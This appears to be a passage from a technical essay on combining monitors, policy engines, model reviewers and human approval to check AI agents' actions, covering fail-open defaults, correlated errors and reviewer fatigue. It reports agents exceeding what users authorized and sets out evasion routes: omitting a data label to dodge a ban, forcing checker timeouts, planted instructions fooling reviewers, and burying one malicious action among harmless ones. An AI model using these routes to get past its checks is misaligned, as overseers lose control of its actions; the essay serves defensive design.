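Microsoft's draft specification for its policy engine requires the engine to deny an action after any unhandled error, with a warning to developers never to change this. Other clauses in the draft allow actions when something is missing or broken.

If a condition refers to a field that doesn't exist, the condition is false. This applies to all nine comparison operators, including "not equal". An author might write the export ban as "deny if approval is not equal to granted", expecting it to cover exports without any approval. But if the approval field is missing, the ban has no effect. It is safer to write a rule that permits exports whose approval equals "granted", followed by a rule that bans all exports. If the field is missing, the first rule doesn't apply and the second blocks the export.

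The draft is inconsistent about external policy engines. If one returns a result with an error message, Microsoft's engine has to skip it and try the next. If all of them fail, the default decision applies, which is normally to allow. However, the fail-closed clause also covers errors in communicating with external engines. The two clauses are compatible only if the fail-closed clause is limited to errors that the connector doesn't catch. The same network outage could then lead to "allow" or "deny", depending on whether the connector catches the error.

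A third gap is that the draft doesn't specify a default for an action whose path is outside the configured root folder. The engine must find no policies for such an action, so that an attacker can't load policies from elsewhere on the disk. The draft's nearest rule, which covers engines that don't use folder policies, allows an action if no policy is loaded. If an implementation applied that rule here, an agent could avoid every policy by supplying a path outside the root.

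### Claude Code hooks

Users of Claude Code can attach their own checkers, called hooks, to fixed points in the agent's work. A hook can be a shell command, a web service, a tool call, a prompt to a model or a second agent. Anthropic's documentation describes four decisions that a hook can return before a tool call:

- deny blocks the call;
- defer pauses a non-interactive session, so that the program that started it can collect an answer and resume later;
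- ask sends the call to the user for approval;
- allow lets the call proceed.

If several hooks return different decisions, the first one in this list wins. This is deny-overrides with two extra outcomes between deny and allow.

A hook that finishes normally without returning a decision counts as silent. The call then goes through Claude Code's usual permission process, which may ask the user, so silence doesn't count as approval. In sessions that can't show a prompt, Claude Code denies a call that needs permission unless another hook decides.

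By default, most failures count as silence too. A command hook reports its result partly through an exit code, a number a program returns when it ends. Code 0 means success and code 2 blocks the call. Any other code is normally a non-blocking error, even 1, the usual failure code on Unix systems. A hook also doesn't block the call if it times out or never starts because its path was mistyped. Claude Code shows an error notice but carries on.

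Users can change this by setting "onFailure" to "block" on a command or web-service hook. A timeout, a failed start, an unexpected exit code, a failed connection or invalid output then blocks the call. Anthropic suggests testing the setting by having the agent run a harmless command while the hook's script is missing. The command should fail with the setting and run without it.

The setting doesn't catch every failure of a model reviewer. If a command hook prints plain text and exits with code 0, Claude Code treats this as success without a decision, so a reviewer that writes "this email should not be sent" instead of the required JSON doesn't block the call. For a web-service hook, the same reply counts as a failure and blocks the call, but an empty reply still counts as silence.

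The default also varies. Hooks that developers build into their own programs with Anthropic's development kit block the tool call when they time out. According to the documentation, a hook that checks user prompts may be a policy gate that must not let prompts through when it fails. On Windows, a failed command hook can block a call if the program Git Bash is missing, but it stops blocking once someone installs Git Bash. A team that relies on a hook should therefore set "onFailure" explicitly.

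### The email with the reviewer silent

Suppose the model reviewer times out on the email with the customer list. The partner-email rule and the injection classifier still permit it, the credential scanner still doesn't apply, and the approval field is still missing. The comparison assumes the following setups:

- XACML 3.0 uses deny-overrides and treats the missing field as an error.
- In Cedar, forbid policies read the approval and the reviewer's verdict directly from the request, and the application omits any value it doesn't have.
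- In Microsoft's engine, the export ban is the "not equal" version and the reviewer is an external engine.
- In Claude Code, the export check is a script that exits with code 1 when it can't find the field, and the reviewer is a web service.

| System | Export rule | Model reviewer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| XACML 3.0 | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate: a deny-based enforcement point blocks, a permit-based one allows |
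| Cedar | Skipped | Skipped | Allow |
| Microsoft's draft | Condition is false | Not consulted, because the partner-email rule matches | Allow |
| Claude Code, default settings | No decision | No decision | Allow |
| Claude Code, "onFailure" set to "block" | Block | Block | Block |

In Cedar and in Claude Code with its default settings, the email goes out because the only two checkers that might have stopped it failed. In Microsoft's engine, the timeout changes nothing. Only XACML's result shows that something is missing, and whether the email goes out still depends on the enforcement point.

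A more careful author could block the email in any of these systems. In Cedar, the export ban would first check that the approval field exists. In Microsoft's engine, the ban on all exports would go above the partner-email rule and below the permission for approved exports.

### Withholding information to get a better result

If a missing fact can switch off a ban, a requester may gain access by leaving that fact out. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, define a policy language as safe if a request with less information never gets more access than the same request with more. Requests must contain nothing false in either kind of language, but they need to be complete only if the language is unsafe.

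A policy that contains only permissions requiring certain facts to be present is safe against withheld information, because leaving out a fact can only make a permission fail. Adding bans or conditions with "not" removes this safety. For example, if a ban covers contractors, a contractor benefits from not mentioning that status.

Crampton and Morisset (2012), in *PTaCL*, call this attribute hiding. Their language handles a missing attribute much as Li and colleagues handle an error. If the decision point can't tell whether a policy applies, it keeps both the policy's result and "not applicable" as possible outcomes. This works only if the decision point knows that something is missing. For example, someone who is both an employee and a contractor might submit only the employee role, and the request would look complete.

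An AI agent fills in much of the request itself. Suppose the mail tool has an optional label for the type of data in an attachment, and the export ban matches the label "customer data". An agent that leaves the label blank, through carelessness or because of a planted instruction, avoids the ban. The Strands Agents documentation warns of a similar mistake with deployment policies. A ban on deploying to "production" doesn't match if the environment is missing or written as "prod". The documentation recommends listing the environments where deployment is permitted, so that a missing or unexpected value blocks the call.

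An attacker can also try to make a checker fail. A very large attachment might exceed a scanner's time limit, and a long conversation might exceed a model reviewer's. If the checker is fail-open, making it fail is as effective as hiding the information from it.

Some omissions are legitimate, however. Li and colleagues describe a policy that permits requests from members of a club and denies requests from people whose income is below a threshold. A member might reasonably prove their membership and keep their income private. Under permit-overrides, trying both possibilities for the income gives a permit each time, so the missing figure doesn't matter. Under deny-overrides, the two possibilities give different verdicts, so the result is indeterminate.

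Facts that matter, like the manager's approval, should come from a source that the agent can't change. The enforcement point can inspect the attachment instead of relying on a label.

### Missing votes and quorums

In a vote, the designer has to decide whether a silent checker still counts in the total. Take again the five independent checkers that each deny 80% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, where a majority of all five blocks 94.2% and 0.86%. If two of them time out, the result depends on how the designer wrote the rule:

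| Rule | Effect of silence | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if three checkers deny | Counts as a permit | 51.2% | 0.1% |
| Follow the majority of votes cast | Doesn't count | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| Allow only if three checkers permit | Counts as a deny | 99.2% | 27.1% |

With five working checkers, the three rules are identical, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal which one a team has chosen.

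Leaving silent checkers out of the total looks like the best compromise here, but it lets one checker decide alone if the other four fail. A quorum prevents this by requiring a minimum number of votes, such as three out of five, before the result counts. If each checker fails independently on 1% of actions, fewer than three answer on only about one action in 100,000. But if three of them call the same model provider, no action can reach a quorum during an outage at that provider.

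Checkers that don't apply to an action shouldn't count against the quorum. Otherwise, the credential scanner would make it harder to send any spreadsheet, even though it doesn't apply to spreadsheets. A crashed checker can't report whether it would have applied, so the software that calls the checkers has to work this out from the type of action.

The method of Li and colleagues also works for votes. PCL counts the possible outcomes of each failed checker and tests whether any combination would change the result. Suppose three model reviewers decide by majority and one times out. If the other two agree, the missing vote can't change the result. With the error rates above, the other two agree on 82% of harmless actions and 68% of harmful ones. The system needs a default decision or a person only when they disagree.

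### Silence in a weighted sum

A log-odds sum can ignore a silent checker only if silence is equally likely for harmful and harmless actions. Otherwise, silence should add

log [P(silent | harmful) / P(silent | harmless)].

In the email example with 1% harmful emails, the classifier's permit lowers the probability of harm to 0.42%. If the system treats the reviewer's timeout as no evidence either way, it allows the email even if a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a false block. But suppose the reviewer times out on 2% of harmless emails and 10% of harmful ones, because attackers bury their instructions in long conversations. The timeout then multiplies the odds of harm by 5 and raises the probability to 2.1%. The system blocks the email because this is just above the 2.0% threshold.

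The missing approval field could also be evidence. If 60% of harmful exports lack the field but only 5% of harmless ones do, its absence multiplies the odds that an export is harmful by 12.

A designer can estimate these likelihood ratios from logs, like any others, but they are less stable than most. A harmless software update can cause thousands of timeouts in a day, which makes silence weaker evidence of harm. Silence becomes stronger evidence if attackers learn how to cause timeouts.

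### Evidence for fail-open or fail-closed

Whether a checker should fail open or fail closed depends mainly on how often an action is harmful when that checker fails and the others would allow it. If this proportion is p, failing closed is better when one missed harm is worse than (1 − p)/p false blocks.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and its reviewer fails on 50 of them. If one in a thousand such actions is harmful, as in ordinary use, failing closed (blocking every action the reviewer fails on) prevents about one harmful action every 20 days and blocks about 1,000 harmless ones in the same period. This is worthwhile only if missing a harmful action is at least 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If attackers cause many of the failures and one in ten of these actions is harmful, the threshold falls to 9 times.

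A team can measure the share of checker failures that involve harmful actions by recording every action on which the checker failed and having people label those actions later. Rerunning the repaired checker on them helps to find the harmful ones, but misses harms that the checker can't recognize. If none of 300 labelled failures is harmful, the team can be 95% confident that the share is below about 1%. This justifies failing open if a missed harm is less than 99 times as bad as a false block. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad, the team would need about 3,000 labelled failures with no harmful actions.

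These records describe only past failures, so the team also needs to test whether an attacker can cause new ones. Testers could submit harmful actions with oversized files, malformed text and very long conversations, and count how often the reviewer times out or crashes. A fail-open reviewer that catches 85% of harmful actions when it works will catch only 68% if attackers can make it fail on one attempt in five.

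## Whether the checkers make the same mistakes

Most of the error rates calculated so far are based on the assumption that the checkers err independently. If three checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, all three miss the same action only 0.1% of the time. But suppose half of each checker's misses are on actions that all three miss for the same reason, such as relying on the same outdated partner list. These actions make up 5% of all harmful ones. If the checkers err independently on the other 95%, joint misses there add only about 0.01 percentage points. All three checkers then miss about 5% of harmful actions, 50 times as many as if all their misses were independent.

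For two checkers with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the joint miss rate is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same actions. In the example, ρ is 0.47 for each pair.

### What shared errors do to each rule

The table uses the same five checkers, which each deny 80% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones. It compares independent errors with a case in which half of each checker's misses, and half of its false blocks, are on actions that all five get wrong.

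| Rule | Harmful blocked, independent | Harmful blocked, half shared | Harmless blocked, independent | Harmless blocked, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 (deny-overrides) | 99.97% | 90.0% | 41.0% | 27.5% |
| 2-of-5 | 99.3% | 89.9% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| 3-of-5 (majority) | 94.2% | 89.0% | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 73.7% | 81.2% | 0.046% | 5.0% |
| 5-of-5 (permit-overrides) | 32.8% | 49.9% | 0.001% | 5.0% |

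Deny-overrides now misses about 10% of harmful actions instead of 0.03%. Extra checkers also help much less. Two of these checkers would catch 88.9% of harmful actions and block 14.7% of harmless ones. Adding the other three raises detection by about one percentage point but nearly doubles the false blocks.

The majority rule blocks six times as many harmless actions as before, and many of the votes to block them are unanimous. Permit-overrides catches more harm than it would if the checkers' errors were independent, because checkers that make mistakes on the same actions are also right on the same actions.

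Because the checkers share errors, the log-odds rule counts the same evidence several times. One denial from these checkers multiplies the odds of harm by 8, so the rule multiplies them by 8⁵, or about 33,000, after five denials. The correct multiplier is 10. If 1% of actions are harmful, the rule gives a 99.7% probability of harm after five denials, but the true probability is 9.2%. After five permits, the rule divides the odds by about 1,800 when it should divide them by 7.

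### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before anyone used language models as checkers. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority of the outputs. Estimates of its reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

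Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more tests and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If programs with these failure rates failed independently, two or more would fail together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed. Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher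 can't explain them.

Supporters of N-version programming objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. A NASA study with 20 programs had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. But Knight and Leveson never concluded that voting was useless, and sets of three programs in their data failed on average about 17 times less often than single programs.

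*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three programming languages, using various models. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

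Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. An agent's checkers can fail together for the same reason. If a company's export policy is unclear about whether a list of email addresses is customer data, the person who writes a rule and a model reviewer may both decide that it isn't.

### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

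*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. They note that their data come from multiple-choice tests and don't establish what causes the similarity.

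These results don't translate directly into joint error rates for checkers. A checker that can only permit or deny an action has just one way to be wrong about it, so the relevant measure is how often two checkers are wrong about the same action.

A reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate. Using the same model for the agent and its reviewer is therefore a poor way to catch the agent's honest mistakes.

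### The effective number of votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often nine models from seven families were wrong on the same items. The models judged how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. Each pair had labels from 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

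Kohli summarizes the overlap as an effective number of votes. If n judges have an average pairwise error correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. As more judges are added, that figure approaches 1/0.39, or 2.6, so no number of similar judges would be equivalent to three independent ones.

Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a judge could be counted as wrong for siding with a minority of people. But on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.7.

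Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels of judges on 400 pairs of responses. Each judge had to choose the better response in each pair. The three frontier judges in the table are GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
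| 3 frontier models from different companies | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| 6 frontier and 5 open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges had the fewest effective votes but the highest majority accuracy. The number of effective votes measures how much the judges' evidence overlaps, not how good it is, so a team shouldn't choose checkers by this number alone.

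The average correlation between judges' votes can fall even when the judges make more mistakes together. Hossain and colleagues relabelled some examples so that a group of judges with the same bias was wrong together more often. The majority verdict became less reliable, but the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

A large panel can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on 14.1% of questions the majority was wrong although some model had the correct answer. If the same held for harmful actions, blocking whenever any checker objects (deny-overrides) would catch most of those that a majority lets through, but it would also block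 many more safe actions.

### Unanimous and wrong

Asking a person to review only the cases where the checkers disagree misses those where they all agree on the wrong verdict. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that three-model panels were unanimous in many of their high-risk errors.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied a medical question-answering system that takes eight answers from one model. If the answers differ, the system retrieves documents and asks again, for up to eight rounds. On the exam questions in the MedQA dataset, the final level of agreement barely predicted whether the answer was right. Its AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer has more agreement than a random wrong one (counting ties as half), was 0.512, where 0.5 is chance.

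This is partly because the system stops as soon as all eight answers agree, so nearly every final vote is eight to nothing. Agreement in the first round was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.677. The experiment also used eight samples from a single small model, and these should share more errors than answers from eight different models would. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement as evidence when model reviewers have discussed an action until they agreed. A system that uses such discussion should at least keep the reviewers' first votes.

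Unanimous first-round answers can also be wrong. All eight answers agreed immediately on 746 MedQA questions, but they were wrong on 100 of them. On a much harder set of questions, 79% of the unanimous first votes were wrong.

### Mixing different kinds of checker

One way to reduce shared mistakes is to combine checkers that fail for different reasons. A planted instruction may fool every model reviewer that reads it, but it can't change the result of a written rule that only looks up an approval in a database.

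Limited evidence suggests that different kinds of checkers share fewer mistakes. The injection classifier and the goal check in Meta's LlamaFirewall missed some of the same AgentDojo attacks, but their success rates imply a correlation of only about 0.16 between the misses, far below the 0.56 among the three frontier judges. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones. Adding the five small models to the six frontier models doubled the number of effective votes and raised majority accuracy slightly, but a panel of just the three frontier judges from different companies did better than all eleven.

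Checkers built on models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60).

Different kinds of checkers can still share a source of error. The partner-email rule and the model reviewer may both depend on the partner list. If the partner list still includes a former partner, the rule permits the email with the customer list, and the reviewer may not flag the recipient.

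### Giving the checkers different information

Rewording the instructions does little to stop models from making the same mistakes. Kohli changed the wording, the order of the labels and the randomness of the output, and the effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced that number to 1.94.

Giving the model new information seems to work better than only telling it to challenge its answer. Wang and colleagues retrieved documents containing arguments against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. Across three datasets, this overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the correct ones. Telling the model to challenge its answer without giving it documents overturned none of the unanimous answers on MedQA.

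Even so, when a verdict changes, it is better to ask a person than to adopt the new answer. In a version of the MedQA test with neutral instructions, the documents overturned 12% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the correct ones. Because most of the answers were correct to begin with, more correct answers were overturned (about 23) than wrong ones (about 12).

For the customer-list email, one reviewer could read the conversation while another receives only the proposed email, the user's original request and the approval records. An instruction planted in a support ticket then can't reach the second reviewer. But this reviewer may also lack the context that makes a harmless email look reasonable.

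More varied checkers also make disagreement more useful. *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) compared teams of five agents built on one model with teams built on two. On a test of common misconceptions, the size of the majority predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the single-model teams and 0.88 for the mixed teams.

### Correcting the weights for dependence

A weighted sum can account for shared errors by using one likelihood ratio for the whole pattern of verdicts instead of multiplying the checkers' separate ratios. Five checkers that permit or deny can produce 32 patterns, and few teams have enough harmful cases to estimate a ratio for each, so they could group the patterns, for example by the number of denials.

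A cruder correction multiplies the summed evidence, excluding the prior, by the effective number of votes divided by the actual number. In the five-checker example, the correlation between misses is 0.44, so the five checkers count as 1.8 votes. After five permits, the corrected sum divides the odds of harm by 15. This is still too much, since the correct figure is 7, but much closer than the uncorrected 1,800.

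Such corrections rarely make the decisions more accurate. A majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the judges by accuracy closed less than 1% of that gap. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on another dataset but did worse than a plain majority on a third. Hossain and colleagues also found no method that consistently beat majority voting. If every checker permits a harmful action, no set of weights can turn their verdicts into a denial.

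The corrections are still useful because they give a more accurate probability of harm. In the example, where 1% of actions are harmful and all five checkers permit the action, they raise the probability from 0.0005% to 0.14%. At 0.14%, the system should block the action or ask a person if a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false block.

### Measuring joint errors

A team can find out whether its checkers make the same mistakes by running all of them on the same labelled actions, some harmful and some harmless, and recording every verdict. It can then apply each combining rule to the recorded verdicts and count the errors, without assuming that the checkers make errors independently. Testing each checker on separate data can't show which errors coincide. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that combining separate test results for a set of language-model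 safeguards gave an estimated false-refusal rate of 60%, but the assembled system's measured rate was 83%.

The team should analyse harmful and harmless actions separately, because an overall error correlation would mostly reflect false blocks. It should also analyse each kind of harm separately, since checkers that miss the same planted instructions may not miss the same leaked keys.

A few hundred harmful cases are enough to detect serious overlap. In 300 cases, the three checkers from the start of this section would jointly miss about 15 if half their misses were shared, and probably none if their misses were independent. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming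 independence when failures must be extremely rare.

The harmful cases should include attempts to get past all the checkers, because attackers will look for weaknesses that the checkers share. The team also needs to repeat the test when a checker changes. For example, if the injection classifier's vendor switches to the model that the reviewer already uses, the classifier may miss fewer attacks on its own, but more attacks may get past both checkers.

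## Joining fixed rules, scored monitors and human review

Many agent systems combine bans, scored monitors and human reviewers. Their designers disagree about whether strong evidence that an action is safe may override a ban, and about how harmful a false block is.

### Whether evidence of safety can outweigh a ban

Decision theory seems to favour weighing the checks' verdicts against each other over letting one rule veto an action. An absolute ban amounts to evidence of infinite strength, and no real rule is that reliable. In Baracaldo's example, the email ban would stop the message to an emergency contact no matter how strongly the other checks indicated that it was right.

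In practice, the other checkers rarely provide strong enough evidence to justify allowing an action that matches a ban. Suppose 30% of the actions that match a ban are harmful, and a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false block. The system should allow such an action only if the other checkers divide the odds of harm by about 430. A permit from the model reviewer in the email example divides them by 6. Four such permits would be enough if the reviewers' errors were independent, but permits from all five checkers that shared half their errors divided the odds by only 7 in total.

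Many bans also concern whether an action is authorized, not how likely it is to cause harm. Certainty that the customer list is going to the right partner doesn't show that anyone entitled to release it has agreed. A monitor can easily confuse the two. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces most permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, the user had asked the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

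Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a stricter category of actions, hard denies, that the classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets outside the company. A user who still wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Joch's *Policy Engine*, the documentation of a small policy project, describes two overrides for unforeseen exceptions. A designated approver can lift one denial once, and the log records the reason and the approver's name. A senior administrator can switch off a single rule for a limited time.

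### Interruptions over a long task

A 2% false-block rate sounds low. But if errors are independent, the probability of at least one false block in a task with 50 actions is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%.

If false blocks come in clusters, fewer tasks have one, but the average is still one per task. To keep the probability that a task has a false block at 10%, the false-block rate per action would have to be about 0.2%.

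How much a false block disrupts the work depends mainly on what happens next. If the system stops and waits for a person, an overnight task may achieve nothing. In auto mode, the agent receives a reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false block often leads to only one retry. Claude Code asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if there is no user to ask. At auto mode's reported false-block rate of 0.4%, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 actions on average, so a session that reaches 20 blocks sooner is worth reviewing.

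### Most blocks are false when harm is rare

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor blocks 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, the monitor blocks 90 of the 100 harmful ones. It also blocks 9,999 harmless actions, so only 0.9% of its blocks are correct.

Better detection hardly changes this. Even if a monitor caught every harmful action, only 1% of its blocks would be correct. Lowering the false-block rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct blocks to 8%, and lowering it to about 0.009% would raise the share to half.

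The monitor makes 111 false blocks for each harm it stops, so it is still worth having if a missed harm is more than 111 times as bad as a false block. But a person who has to review every block will see 111 harmless actions for each harmful one and may stop looking closely.

### Auto mode's two stages

By November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default. Fixed rules settle many actions before they reach the classifier. For example, Claude Code allows file reads and edits inside the project folder because the user can undo an edit through version control. It also follows the user's allow rules, except those broad enough to let the agent run any code.

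The classifier handles the rest in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. If that answer is to block, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Neither stage sees the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so the agent's arguments and any instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier directly.

| | False blocks (10,000 real calls) | Missed harms (52 real cases) | Missed harms (1,000 synthetic data thefts) |
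|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the real cases, the agent did more than its user had authorized. The system blocks an action only if both stages object. This is a 2-of-2 rule, so as usual it makes fewer false blocks but misses more harms. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, adding the second stage is worthwhile unless a missed harm is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false block. Even with both stages, only about 2% of blocks are correct at that rate of harm.

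With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The rate also depends on the kind of task. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. That test used deliberately difficult scenarios, and some of the actions never reached the classifier.

### What people catch

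People are not a reliable alternative if they have to approve every action. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts are presumably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

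People and auto mode's classifier both stopped 137 of the commands, people alone stopped 6, and the classifier alone stopped 800. Letting either one block a command would therefore raise detection only from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%. If people could instead release whatever the classifier blocked, and judged those commands no better than in the study, only 13% of all the commands would stay blocked.

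Anthropic sells the product it tested. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. People may also do better with other kinds of question. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, although many of those rejections are probably unrelated to safety.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how reviewer fatigue affects a guard that refers actions to a person. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points per review, to a minimum of 20%. With C set to 25 and a difficult set of 125 coding actions, referring every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while referring 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

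An attacker can exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a guard that referred 88% of routine actions to human review, and never against one that referred 26%. These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, and Turan presents them as a reason to study real reviewers.

### Deny, approve, allow

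Human approval can be one of the outcomes that the rules combine. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) propose a policy system for company agents with three outcomes: deny, approve and allow. "Approve" means a person has to approve the action before it runs. If several policies match, deny outranks approve, which outranks allow. If none matches, the system denies the action.

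For example, one policy may allow a maintenance agent to use a database, and another may require an administrator's approval for deletions in production. A production deletion matches both, so the agent has to wait for approval. The broad permission doesn't remove the approval requirement, just as a permission can't lift a ban under deny-overrides. If a third policy forbids deletions during an audit, the system denies the action without asking anyone to approve it. Claude Code's hooks follow a similar order.

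The proposal gives two conflicting rules for combining policies. Its formal definition compares the policies' priority numbers first and uses the order deny, approve, allow only to break ties, so a permission with priority 200 would beat a ban with priority 100. Its description of how policies combine leaves out priority and has deny win whenever a request matches both a permission and a ban, so bans have a reliable veto only under this second rule.

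### A layered rule

The pieces fit together like this:

```
decide(action):
    if a ban matches and nobody entitled to lift it has approved:
        return BLOCK
    if no authority rule permits the action:
        return BLOCK
    p = probability of harm, from the scored monitors
    if p > high:
        return BLOCK
    if p > low, or the system could not evaluate a ban:
        return ASK
    return ALLOW
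```

ASK sends the action to a person and blocks it if nobody answers in time. The monitors can stop an action that the authority rules permit, but a low score can't create a permission or lift a ban.

Several parts of this sequence have precedents. Cedar and UPA let a ban veto an action, and they deny by default. The weighted sum comes from the work on expert advice and sensors. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) runs a phone agent's low-risk actions automatically and sends the others to a second model, which can recommend asking the user. The complete sequence is an illustration, as is the treatment of a ban that the system can't evaluate, and other arrangements are possible. Auto mode, for instance, lets the user's narrow allow rules skip the classifier, which is faster but leaves those actions unchecked by the monitors.

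### How wide the middle band should be

The limits "low" and "high" depend on how good the person is. Let M be the cost of a missed harm and c the cost of asking, both measured in false blocks. The person stops a share h of harmful actions and wrongly stops a share g of harmless ones. For an action with probability of harm p, the expected costs are:

- allow: pM
- block: 1 − p
- ask: c + p(1 − h)M + (1 − p)g

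The action belongs in the middle band if asking a person has the lowest expected loss of the three options. The table is based on the assumptions that a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a false block, that asking is a tenth as bad as a false block, and that the person wrongly stops 3% of harmless actions.

| Harmful actions the person stops | Middle band (probability of harm) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3% to 14.6% |
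| 50% | 0.5% to 3.4% |
| 13.6% (average in Anthropic's study) | 1.90% to 1.97% |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | None |

If the reviewer is as inattentive as the average tester, the band almost disappears, and the system might as well use the single threshold of 2.0%. A wide band also gives the reviewer more questions, which may tire them and lower h. If h falls, the designer has to narrow the band again.

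### The email in the layered rule

The email with the customer list goes through the layers as follows:

1. The export ban can't be evaluated because the approval field is missing. The credential scanner doesn't cover spreadsheets. No ban is known to match, so the email isn't blocked yet.
2. The partner-email rule permits the email, which gives the agent the authority it needs.
3. The injection classifier permits the email and the model reviewer denies it. With the error rates assumed earlier, the probability of harm is 4.3%.
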